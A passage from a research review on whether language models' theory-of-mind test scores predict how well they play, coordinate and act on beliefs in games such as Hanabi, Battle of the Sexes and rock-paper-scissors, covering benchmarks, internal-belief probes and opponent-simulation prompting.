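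Riemer and colleagues themselves had to score prediction separately from play to find that models predict well but play badly. They also concede that literal theory of mind is enough when an AI system only offers insights and a human makes the decision. They object to treating a prediction score as evidence that a model is ready to act.

The strictest form of the third view, that only actual play is informative, seems too strong. Beaumaster and Schrater devised a check to estimate whether a team will benefit from a model's beliefs without the model taking part in a game. It combines how often each belief is wrong, how often pairs of beliefs are wrong together, and how much those errors hurt performance in simulated games with planted mistakes. They compared it with the accuracy threshold on 57 combinations of team and game setting, using 20 random splits of the data. The accuracy threshold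 approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful combinations per split, and the new check approved none. In Hanabi, the check also did better than trial games with the model itself when 20 or fewer were available, but trial games caught up at about 40 and were better from 80 onward.

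## Whether theory-of-mind test scores predict play

Beaumaster and Schrater's check requires simulated games for every new setting. A written theory-of-mind test takes far less work, because it needs no opponents and produces one score per model. That score would help in choosing a model to play or negotiate if higher-scoring models also did better in games. So far, theory-of-mind scores have separated very weak models from competent ones but have been a poor guide to performance among competent models, though few studies have measured both the scores and game performance well.

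### From false-belief tests to SimpleToM

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models false-belief tests of the Sally-Anne type. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) recounts that the models passed tests meant for children, which led to the claim that theory of mind had emerged in them without anyone training them for it. According to Pechon-Elkins and Chun, Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of his tasks, and compared this with the level of six-year-olds.

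In 2023 Tomer Ullman objected that trivial changes to the stories used in theory-of-mind tests made models fail. In the Sally-Anne story, for example, Sally might watch through a window while Anne moves the marble. A model that has only learned how such stories usually end would still answer that Sally will look in the basket, where she left it. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models directly with people, but researchers still dispute what a high score means.

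Most of these tests measure only whether a model can tell what a character believes. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether models can predict and judge the character's behavior, using 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks some information. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 8 of the 21 models.

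| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8 | 22.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Guessing would score 50% on every question, so the lowest figures reflect a systematic mistake. Claude 3 Opus almost always said the character was unaware, then judged her behavior unreasonable in nine stories out of ten, as if she had known.

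In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. Instructions to think step by step didn't help, because its reasoning covered the danger of the snake but left out the fact that the neighbor couldn't see it.

Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness worked much better, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behavior and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42.2% on judgment. Evidently, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could use the belief when the prompt drew attention to it, but mostly failed to bring it up unprompted.

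A high score in the first column is weak evidence of theory of mind, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. This may be why Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored 91.8% while the 3B version scored 62.1%.

The newest model in the study is GPT-5, from 2025, and later models may do better. But scores didn't always rise with general ability. GPT-5 did no better on behavior than Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, and it did worse than DeepSeek-R1 on both behavior and judgment.

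SimpleToM doesn't measure play, since the model never makes a move or earns a payoff. Its first question is about what a character believes, and its second is about what the character will do. Both test what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, yet models do much worse on the second. A model's score for stating beliefs therefore doesn't reliably indicate even how well it predicts behavior, and playing well also requires choosing a good response to that behavior.

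### An independent test set against games

The most direct approach is to compare models' scores on a theory-of-mind test unrelated to any particular game with their results in games. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, came close to this with eight openly available models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tested theory of mind with SimpleToM's question about awareness. The games included Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain obvious clues; several versions of the word-guessing game Wordle; and a game in which one player describes a grid so that the other can pick it out from three.

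Theory-of-mind scores correlated more strongly with results in these games than with scores on two large sets of exam-style questions. This would be expected if the games require an understanding of other people and the exams don't. But Momentè and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as speculative, and they single out working memory and emotional intelligence, not theory of mind, as the abilities that correlated significantly only with the games.

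Eight models are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship. Momentè and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of models two tests put in the same order. Eight models make 28 pairs, and the two orders must match for at least 23 of them for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level on an exact test.

A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. Larger models tend to be better at both tests and games, so size alone could produce a correlation. The awareness question is a weak test because, as already described, the correct answer is always "no". One of the games, Private/Shared, also contains its own belief test. A customer fills in a form with a service agent, and after each turn a third agent checks what the customer believes the service agent already knows.

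These games also mostly reward communicating well with a partner, so they provide little evidence about beating an opponent. A full answer would need win rates and scores on an independent theory-of-mind test for several dozen models, with some control for general ability. This study lacks win rates and includes too few models.

### Belief scores taken from Hanabi games

Researchers can avoid the mismatch between test and game by measuring beliefs during play. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models this way in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Each model played 30 to 50 games in teams of five copies of itself.

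Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient then wrote down what it took the hint to mean. After the game, another language model rated how well these statements matched, giving two scores. The first-order score measures how closely the recipient's interpretation matched the stated reason, and the second-order score measures how closely the prediction matched the recipient's interpretation.

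Across the 14 models, the first-order score correlated with the game score at 0.76 and the second-order score at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. Fourteen models are too few to establish this. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first-order correlation and from about 0.07 to 0.85 for the second-order one, and the difference between the two correlations could well be due to chance (p is about 0.11).

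Even the 0.76 correlation is weaker evidence than a correlation with an independent test would be, because the belief scores and game scores come from the same games. If a hint can only mean "play this card", the recipient will probably interpret it correctly and play the right card, which raises both scores without any special skill on the recipient's part. The recipient is also a copy of the player who gave the hint, and the two may describe it in similar words for that reason alone.

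A selection of the results shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. All figures are out of 100.

| Model | First-order score | Second-order score | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 20.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 72.6 | 54.5 | 19.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 59.7 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8 | 72.5 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 30.0 |

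Llama 3.3 70B did better than Qwen3 30B on both kinds of belief, but its game score was only slightly more than a third of Qwen3 30B's. One plausible reason is that Qwen3 30B was trained to reason at length before answering, which may help it decide when a card is safe to play. This reversal would be evidence of separate abilities only if it recurred in new games.

In a 2026 study of 17 models playing Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues varied how much the players were told. Their main experiments had no belief score to correlate with play. One comparison added the game software's deductions about the cards, advice on strategy and instructions to estimate probabilities. Models trained to reason at length mostly improved, with Gemini 2.5 Flash gaining 4.4 points out of 25. All but one of the other models got worse, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points on average. The deductions alone may not be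 responsible, since the advice and instructions were added at the same time. But the same information helped some models and hindered others, which is a reason to expect any belief score to predict play better for some models than for others.

The two studies also differ on which models play well. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 were nearly level in Liang and colleagues' games, where R1's score of 30 is equivalent to 7.5 points on Hanabi's usual 25-point scale. In Ramesh and colleagues' games, R1 and other reasoning models generally scored above 13, while GPT-4.1 and the other models without built-in reasoning scored below 10. The studies used different prompts and team sizes. If such differences can turn a near tie into a large gap, a belief score that predicts results in one version of Hanabi may not predict them in another.

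### Tasks with a question-and-answer twin

A cleaner comparison keeps the content of a task the same and changes only whether the model answers questions or acts. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 tasks of this kind, called NCP-ExploreToM. The model is given a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with and has to produce them by moving people and objects.

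Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can put the machine in the kitchen, send Liam in to see it, send him out and then move the machine to the lobby. Liam still believes it is in the kitchen because he didn't see it being moved. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, such as Ava's mistaken belief about where Liam thinks the machine is, and can combine up to three goals that must all hold at the end. The characters go where the model sends them and never talk, so the tasks require planning theory of mind but involve no persuasion.

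For the twin, a program generates a story in which all the goals come true. The model then answers a question about each part of the outcome, such as where the machine is and where Liam thinks it is. It passes only if every answer is right.

Slater and colleagues tested six models and 40 human participants. The participants did the acting tasks, but not the twins, by dragging people and objects around on a screen. Each did 15 tasks, enough to cover the whole set once. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human group. The comparison doesn't obviously favor either side, since the participants had all passed two simple practice tasks but were paid volunteers with no expertise and used a different interface from the models.

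People and models did better when the characters' beliefs all had to be true than when some had to be false. Creating a true belief only requires letting a character see what is there, while creating a false one also requires hiding something. The next table covers the 440 tasks with at least one false belief, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Passed the twin | Completed the task | Failed the task after passing the twin | Failed the task after failing the twin |
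|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 64% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 48% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 18% | 27% |

Across all six models, twin scores and task scores correlate at about 0.81, but this correlation depends on the two Haiku models, which did badly at both. Among the other four, the order reverses. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best twin score and completed the fewest tasks, while GPT-5 had the worst twin score and completed the most. Their twin scores all lie within about seven points of each other, so the exact order means little. Still, the twin scores did not predict that GPT-5 would complete more than twice as many tasks as Gemini.

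Slater and colleagues also used the twins to predict results task by task. They calculated how much more likely a model was to fail a task if it had failed the twin, as a share of the largest increase possible. On this measure, 0 means failing the twin makes failing the task no more likely, and 1 means it guarantees failing the task. The result was 0.36 for Sonnet, 0.32 for Gemini, 0.15 for Opus and 0.09 for GPT-5. They conclude that failures on the twin are moderately useful for predicting task failures in the middle group but not useful for GPT-5.

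The contrast with GPT-5 is less sharp than this suggests. GPT-5 rarely fails, so its largest possible increase is bigger, which lowers its figure. In percentage points, failing the twin raised the failure rate by 21 for Sonnet, 13 for Gemini, 9 for GPT-5 and 7 for Opus, which puts GPT-5 within the range of the middle group. When Slater and colleagues gave GPT-5 more tasks with four or five goals, its difference shrank to about 5 points. The twin was a weak predictor for every model here except Sonnet.

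GPT-5 does stand out in that acting was no harder for it than answering questions. It passed 74 tasks only in the acting form and 62 only in the question form, whereas Gemini passed 16 only in the acting form and 238 only in the question form. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to work as agents may make tasks easier for them in an acting format. The question form may also be harder because the model has to follow a story generated by a program, while a model that acts can choose a short route with effects that are easy to track.

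These tasks still differ from strategic play because no character resists, has its own goals or tries to mislead the model, and the only payoff is success or failure. But they show that a model's answers to questions about beliefs can be a poor predictor of how well it uses beliefs to complete a task, even when the content is nearly identical.

### Coordinating without communication

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested belief tracking in a game where success depends on the partner's choice. Two copies of a model see the same four words and win only if they pick the same one without communicating. The solution is a Schelling point, an option that stands out to both players as the one the other is likely to choose.

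In one scenario, one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor, both should pick "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor should realize this.
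- If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick "bicycle", the only word unconnected with either.

Each of 14 models played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated on the expected word almost every time in the first two conditions, but struggled in the third unless it was prompted to think about what the other player knew. Most other models coordinated on the expected word in only 20% to 30% of games in the second condition. Two players choosing at random would both choose it about 6% of the time, so these models did better than chance but still failed in most games.

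In the second condition, the better-informed player usually caused the failure by picking its own word or the shared one, overlooking its partner's ignorance. The Sally-Anne test is meant to detect a similar mistake. Rocca and colleagues also found many games in which both players tracked each other's knowledge correctly but still failed to coordinate. In those games, the problem was turning correct beliefs into a choice.

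Rocca and colleagues contrast these results with models' high scores on traditional tests. However, they took those scores from earlier research and did not give the tests to their own 14 models, so the study can't show how well a test score would have predicted coordination. The split between the two kinds of failure is also uncertain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the errors without a formal check against human judgments.

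### How stable the scores are

A correlation between belief scores and play is reliable only if the records behind it are. In the first release of their study of seven models, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported a correlation of −0.95 between predicting a partner's state of mind and succeeding in their bluffing game with secret numbers. They measured the first ability with a game in which a storyteller gives a clue and predicts how confident the guesser will be. The result suggested that models good at understanding partners were bad at outwitting opponents.

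When they checked the transcripts, they found that the result was invalid. They had limited the length of each response, and models that reason at length often ran out of space before giving an answer. The software then silently entered a fixed move. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 turns in the bluffing game, so almost all of its apparent strategy was the fixed move. The error also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly, because they had won easily against opponents whose moves the software was entering.

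Only four models had valid results for both abilities. The correlation between the abilities was −0.98 with the original ratings and −0.36 (interval −0.96 to 0.85) after the correction. Four models are too few to settle the question, since even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of 0.083. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their claim of a trade-off and concluded that their data could neither establish nor refute one.

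The corrected data contain one strong positive correlation, 0.89, between predicting a partner's state of mind and success in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It is based on five models and drops to about 0.2 without GPT-5-mini, which was far ahead of the rest at predicting the partner's state of mind.

The wording of a game can also change how a model plays. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game to two models in three ways, with the same payoffs each time. When Claude Haiku 4.5 held a low number, it bluffed 58% to 59% of the time under every description. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and 65% to 67% under the other two. The new descriptions also made the range of legal claims more prominent, which may explain part of the increase. A score that predicted GPT-4o-mini's play under the original description would have been badly wrong under the other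 two.

A model's score for reading an opponent depends just as much on how that opponent plays. In *Observer, Not Player*, three models watched 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and tried to name both players' strategies from a list. OpenAI's o3 named both correctly in 57.5% of rounds when one player always chose paper and the other favored rock. That fell to 41.5% when both players mixed their moves in fixed proportions, and to 0.5% when one player reacted to the other's play. A test with only predictable opponents would have greatly overstated how well o3 reads an adaptive one.

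The models in that study only observed, so it has no data on whether better observers win more. The study left out play on the grounds that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modeling and luck in a single number. For the same reason, a weak correlation between test scores and play is hard to interpret. Reading the opponent may matter little in that game, or it may matter a good deal while planning and luck decide most matches.

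## Whether models act on what they believe about an opponent

The belief-action gap is the payoff a player loses by not choosing the best response to its own belief. Suppose b(x) is the probability the player gives to the opponent's move x, and u(a, x) is the player's payoff from action a. If the player chooses action c, then

gap = max over a of Σ b(x) × u(a, x) − Σ b(x) × u(c, x)

A gap of zero doesn't mean that the player did well, because the belief may be wrong. In some games, it also doesn't show that the player acted on the belief. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal gives a better result whatever the other player does, so a player who betrays has no gap under any belief.

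To measure the gap, researchers first have to find out what a model believes, and this is the hard part.

### GPT-4 and the partner who took turns

In Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose one of two options. If they choose the same one, the player who prefers it earns 10 and the other earns 7. If they choose differently, neither earns anything. People often take turns getting their favorite. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favorite. GPT-4 chose its own favorite in all ten rounds, so it earned 10 in every other round and nothing in the rest. Its total was 50, and taking turns would have earned it 85.

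To check whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move. It predicted correctly from round 5 onward, and from round 3 when it read the same game as an outside observer. So in round 6, GPT-4 could predict that its partner would choose the option GPT-4 liked less. Matching that choice would have earned it 7 points, but it chose its own favorite and earned 0.

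The result held when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options or the cover story. When they gradually changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it switched to that option and stuck to it just as firmly.

The researchers then told GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 began to take turns from round 5, the round in which its predictions had become correct. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played Battle of the Sexes against the version that predicted first scored higher and coordinated with it more often. Scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not clearly change.

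Asking a model to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own doesn't always make it act on the prediction. In experiments by Riemer and colleagues, Mistral Large 2 still had a regret of 1.72 per round in Battle of the Sexes with a similar prompt. Following its own predictions would have reduced this to 0.42.

Newer models vary in how well they coordinate. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that in repeated Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination, GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to coordinate. These results cover only the models' choices, so we can't tell from them whether the weaker models predicted their opponent's moves badly or predicted them well but didn't act on the predictions.

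Even GPT-4 may not have had a belief that it failed to act on. The researchers limited its answer to one token (a word or part of a word), so it had no room to reason before it chose. It may have formed the prediction only when asked for one, in which case it had no belief to ignore when it made its original choices.

### Decoding beliefs from inside a model

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu avoided this problem by looking for beliefs in a model's internal activity at the moment it chooses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* describes their experiments on three openly available models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three games:

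- In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time. The model sees the payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds, but it isn't told how often its opponent tends to choose A.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold a card numbered from 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, four players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them doesn't know, and then vote on who that player is.

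For each hidden fact, such as the opponent's card, the researchers trained a linear probe to estimate it from a weighted sum of the model's internal values, and they also asked the model directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a cruder readout.

The comparison favors the probes. In the matrix games, each probe learned from 2,600 games how to turn the model's internal activity into an estimate, whereas the model had to answer without practice. So the difference probably overstates how much information the models contain but leave out of their answers.

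### How much the models lost

Sobotka and colleagues then computed what each model would have earned in 1,000 matrix games if it had played the best response to its decoded belief. The best response would have beaten the model's own play in about 95% of games. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs also did better than the models' own play.

The 95% figure is a poor measure of the size of the loss, because the researchers compared the best response with the probabilities that the model gave to A and B. A model that gave 90% to the better action would still count as doing worse than the best response, because of the other 10%. However, the models still did worse when the researchers counted only the action to which each model gave the highest probability.

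A better measure is a scale from random choice (0%) to the best possible play (100%). Llama 3.1 70B scored 34.4%, while the best response to its decoded belief would have scored 97.5%.

But the opponent mattered little in most of these games. The researchers drew each payoff at random between 0 and 10, so in half of all such games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B pays 9.6 or 7.9 and A pays 4.2 or 4.4. Given how the researchers drew the payoffs and the opponents, a player could ignore the opponent's past moves, assume that every opponent chooses A and B equally often, and still choose the better action in about 86% of games.

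| Way of choosing | Share of the distance from random to best possible play |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's own play | 34.4% |
| Best response, assuming that every opponent chooses evenly | about 87% |
| Best response to Llama's decoded belief | 97.5% |

Llama would therefore have done far better by comparing the payoffs correctly, even with no information about its opponent. Its gap meets the definition above, but most of it comes from simple calculation errors rather than from failing to use the information it had about the opponent.

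Part of the failure came from a non-strategic preference for the label "A". Llama often gave the best response to the decoded belief a probability above 90% when that action was labeled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labeled "B". The preference for "A" persisted even when the researchers listed "B" first.

### What has changed in newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, has almost closed the gap between its stated beliefs and its play in two-action games. The best response to its stated belief would have beaten its actual play in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three actions.

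The three-action games are a better test of whether a model uses its belief, because fewer of them have an action that is best whatever the opponent does. If payoffs are random, one in nine three-action games has such an action, compared with half of two-action games. But three actions also require more arithmetic, so the increase doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 mini neglected its belief or miscalculated.

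GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning first, but the researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered. Both showed little of the preference for particular letters and stated more accurate beliefs in almost every setting. The payoff comparison did not include them, so the size of their gap is unknown.

All the models got worse at revising their beliefs as a game went on. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, the first choosing A 28% of the time and the second 63%. Each choice of A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. In early rounds, Llama's decoded belief changed by about the right amount. Later it changed too little, and by round 10 the correlation between its actual and correct revisions had fallen to less than half its starting value. The same happened with the stated beliefs of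 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more slowly.

### Whether the probe reads a belief the model uses

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models use the beliefs that the probes decode. They used the probes to add a pattern to a model's internal activity that should make it believe, for example, that its opponent chooses A more often. They then compared the model's choices with those it made when the opponent actually chose A more often.

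In the matrix games, steering moved choices in the right direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss 20B worked about as often as chance. Steering also had no reliable effect in The Chameleon, though the researchers had to use the cruder readout. So the decoded information influences what models do, but only a little.

One explanation is that a model has the belief but converts it badly into action. Another is that its choice depends on a richer internal representation, and the probe has found only part of it. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the second explanation is one way the first could happen, because the network's next layer could use the accurate estimate directly, yet the model fails to make use of it.

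This is a good argument that the model wastes information, but a model can have information without having a belief. Similarly, a shop owner may have the receipts that show her busiest hour of the week, but she has no belief about which hour it is until she adds them up.

To help determine whether the model or the probe did the computation, the researchers trained a second predictor, of the same simple kind as the probe, on the written record of the game instead of the model's internal activity. It did no better than chance at identifying the opponent's type or the game's equilibrium, while the probe did well above chance. The model must therefore have done some of the computation needed to identify them.

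However, the second predictor did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's tendency to choose A, which the payoff comparison depends on. The probe itself may therefore have counted up moves that the model had only stored. The models' stated beliefs avoid this objection, but they are open to the earlier one, that asking about a belief can create it.

Models can also play well when probes can't reliably detect the relevant belief. In another experiment, the model knew that its opponent was one of two types. When the prompt stated how often each type chose A, probes for the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each would play, accuracy fell and was sometimes close to guessing. Yet in this harder version, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%,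 both more often than in the easier version.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models responded directly to the payoffs and past moves, without first deciding which type they faced.

### When bad predictions improve play

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 251 people, 67 in an inspection game and 184 in rock-paper-scissors. Asking a model for a prediction raised its payoff even though the predictions were worse than chance.

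In the inspection game, the participant played an employee who decided whether to work or shirk, and a program played an employer who decided whether to inspect. The employee succeeded by working when the employer inspected and by shirking when the employer didn't. The paper's formulas and averages imply that a success earned 50 and a failure earned nothing. The program tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect the employee's expectations. Each game lasted 150 rounds.

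| Player | Average payoff, standard prompt | Average payoff, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Humans | about 27.3 | not tested | not tested |

An employee who tossed a coin in every round would average 25 against any employer. With the standard prompt, the three older models did much worse than that. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, and the employer exploited this by inspecting them most of the time. When these models had to predict first, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds, which made them much harder to exploit.

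This explains how Gemini could gain from bad predictions. In this game, an employee who acts on a prediction succeeds exactly when the prediction is right. Gemini succeeded in about 28% of rounds with the standard prompt and 45% when it predicted first. Predictions that are right 45% of the time are worse than chance, but acting on them is still much better than succeeding in 28% of rounds. The other two models fit the same pattern. DeepSeek succeeded in 50% of rounds with predictions no better than chance, and GPT-4.1 in 56% with predictions somewhat better than chance.

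If the models followed their predictions, predicting first left almost no gap between belief and action, and only the quality of the predictions limited them. Even so, most of the gain over the standard prompt came from giving up a habit that the employer could exploit. Of the eight groups of players, those that switched more often between working and shirking also earned more (correlation 0.74, interval 0.06 to 0.95).

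GPT-5's payoff did not differ significantly from the human average, but neither was far above 25. The result shows that both could avoid exploitation by this employer, but it is weaker evidence of how well they could exploit it.

Rock-paper-scissors separated them more clearly. Participants played 40 rounds against each of three programs. The simplest followed the frequencies of its own past moves, the second tried to anticipate the participant, and the third tried to anticipate a participant who was anticipating it. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. Its score rose by about 0.06 points per round with each step up in the opponent's sophistication, while the human score fell by about 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23.

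GPT-5 had advantages besides skill. The models saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds per move and had to remember earlier rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would make the comparison stronger.

Predicting first did not raise DeepSeek's average score in this game, but as opponents became more sophisticated, its score fell only half as steeply. Since the average stayed the same, DeepSeek must have scored higher against the most sophisticated program and lower against the simplest.

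To estimate how the players reasoned, the researchers also fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to each group's moves. In the inspection game, the best fit for both people and GPT-5 was a model in which players consider how their own choices influence the opponent. When DeepSeek made a prediction before choosing, the best fit was "fictitious play", in which a player estimates the opponent's habits and chooses the best response.

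This method can't detect a gap between belief and action, because it infers beliefs from actions on the assumption that players act on what they believe. The result for DeepSeek is also unsurprising, since the prompt told it to predict and then choose, which is fictitious play. With the standard prompt, the best-fitting model for DeepSeek learns only from its own rewards. But in simulations of new games, that model chose to work in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for DeepSeek, so it described DeepSeek's behavior poorly.

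The same approach estimates how often each player in rock-paper-scissors reasoned exactly one step beyond the opponent. Players who did this more often tended to score higher, but the correlations were only 0.18 for DeepSeek, 0.16 for people and 0.12 for GPT-5, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Simulating the opponent

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) specifies how the model should predict its opponents' moves, rather than only asking it for a prediction. Before the model chooses its own move, the program opens a separate session for each opponent, gives the language model in that session the public record of the opponent's play, and asks what it would do in that position. The model choosing the move then receives these simulated moves as predictions. At level 2, the simulated opponents respond directly to the situation,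 while at level 3 they first simulate everyone else in the same way.

One of the test games shows how the levels work. Five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever is closest to 80% of the average wins. If the other players average 50, a good answer is about 40. If they have all reasoned this way and chosen about 40, a good answer is about 32. In the first round, GPT-4 chose 38.4 on average at level 2 and 32.8 at level 3.

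The researchers also used an auction in which players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought, and a negotiation over how to divide a pool of fruit. The table shows GPT-4's average results at level 2 and with four other methods, against opponents that also used GPT-4.

| Method | Number game, rounds won | Auction, days survived | Negotiation, games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 16% | 6.5 | 39% |
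| Reason step by step | 42% | 7.4 | 54% |
| Draft, criticize and revise | 37% | 7.7 | 54% |
| Predict opponents, then choose | 40% | 6.2 | 54% |
| Simulate opponents separately (level 2) | 65% | 9.0 | 59% |

(The paper prints 32% for step-by-step reasoning in the number game, but the seven results it lists average 42%.)

Simulating the opponents worked best in all three games, although its lead in the negotiation was small. The better results came with more accurate beliefs about the opponents. From the first round of the number game onward, the simulated moves were closer to the opponents' actual moves than ordinary predictions were.

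However, GPT-4 was predicting other copies of GPT-4, so it could do well by considering what it would choose itself. When GPT-3.5 used the method against GPT-4 opponents, its share of rounds won in the number game rose only from 16% to 29%. GPT-3.5 was also weaker in other ways, so this doesn't show how much of GPT-4's gain came from playing against itself. Matches against people or unrelated models would be a better test.

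Level 3 could in principle do worse than level 2 by overestimating how much a simple opponent reasons. Against opponents who answered directly, level 3 won 77% of rounds in the number game, compared with 82% for level 2. Against level-2 opponents, level 3 won 60%, compared with 52% for level 2. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they could easily be due to chance because each figure is based on about 100 rounds.

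The method helped less in open-ended conversation. Zhang and colleagues tried it on SOTOPIA, a set of role-played social situations in which another language model grades how well each character does. GPT-4o's overall score rose from 3.51 to 3.59, a difference that was not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 70B improved more, from 2.98 to 3.52, nearly matching GPT-4o.

### Better beliefs or more reasoning

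Asking a model for a prediction also makes it write more before it chooses, and the extra reasoning might help regardless of its subject. Zhang and colleagues compared predicting first with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and found that asking for a prediction added nothing. The two methods performed equally well in the negotiation and almost equally well in the number game, and predicting first did worse in the auction. Akata and colleagues and Sohail and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the gains they found may have come largely from letting the models think before they answered.

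Simulating opponents in separate sessions seems to have helped because it produced more accurate predictions. The extra reasoning doesn't explain the advantage. Having GPT-4 criticize and revise its own answer also took several steps, but did no better than a single round of step-by-step reasoning in two of the three games. Zhang and colleagues also report that simulation beat other methods that used similar amounts of computation.

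Sobotka and colleagues ran the opposite test, improving the models' information without letting them reason. They wrote the decoded belief into the prompt and required an immediate answer. The models' choices changed a great deal, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. The belief did have some benefit for Llama, whose choices became less dependent on the letter "A". A good estimate of the opponent was not enough for these models, which also needed to be able to work out a response.

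The disclosure test by Shadarevian and colleagues showed that later models can do much more with a belief that someone supplies. Models that reason at length may also need less prompting to form a belief. Sobotka and colleagues read Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning in the matrix games and found that the model wrote down its belief about the opponent's strategy without being asked.

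## Whether persuasion requires a model of the listener

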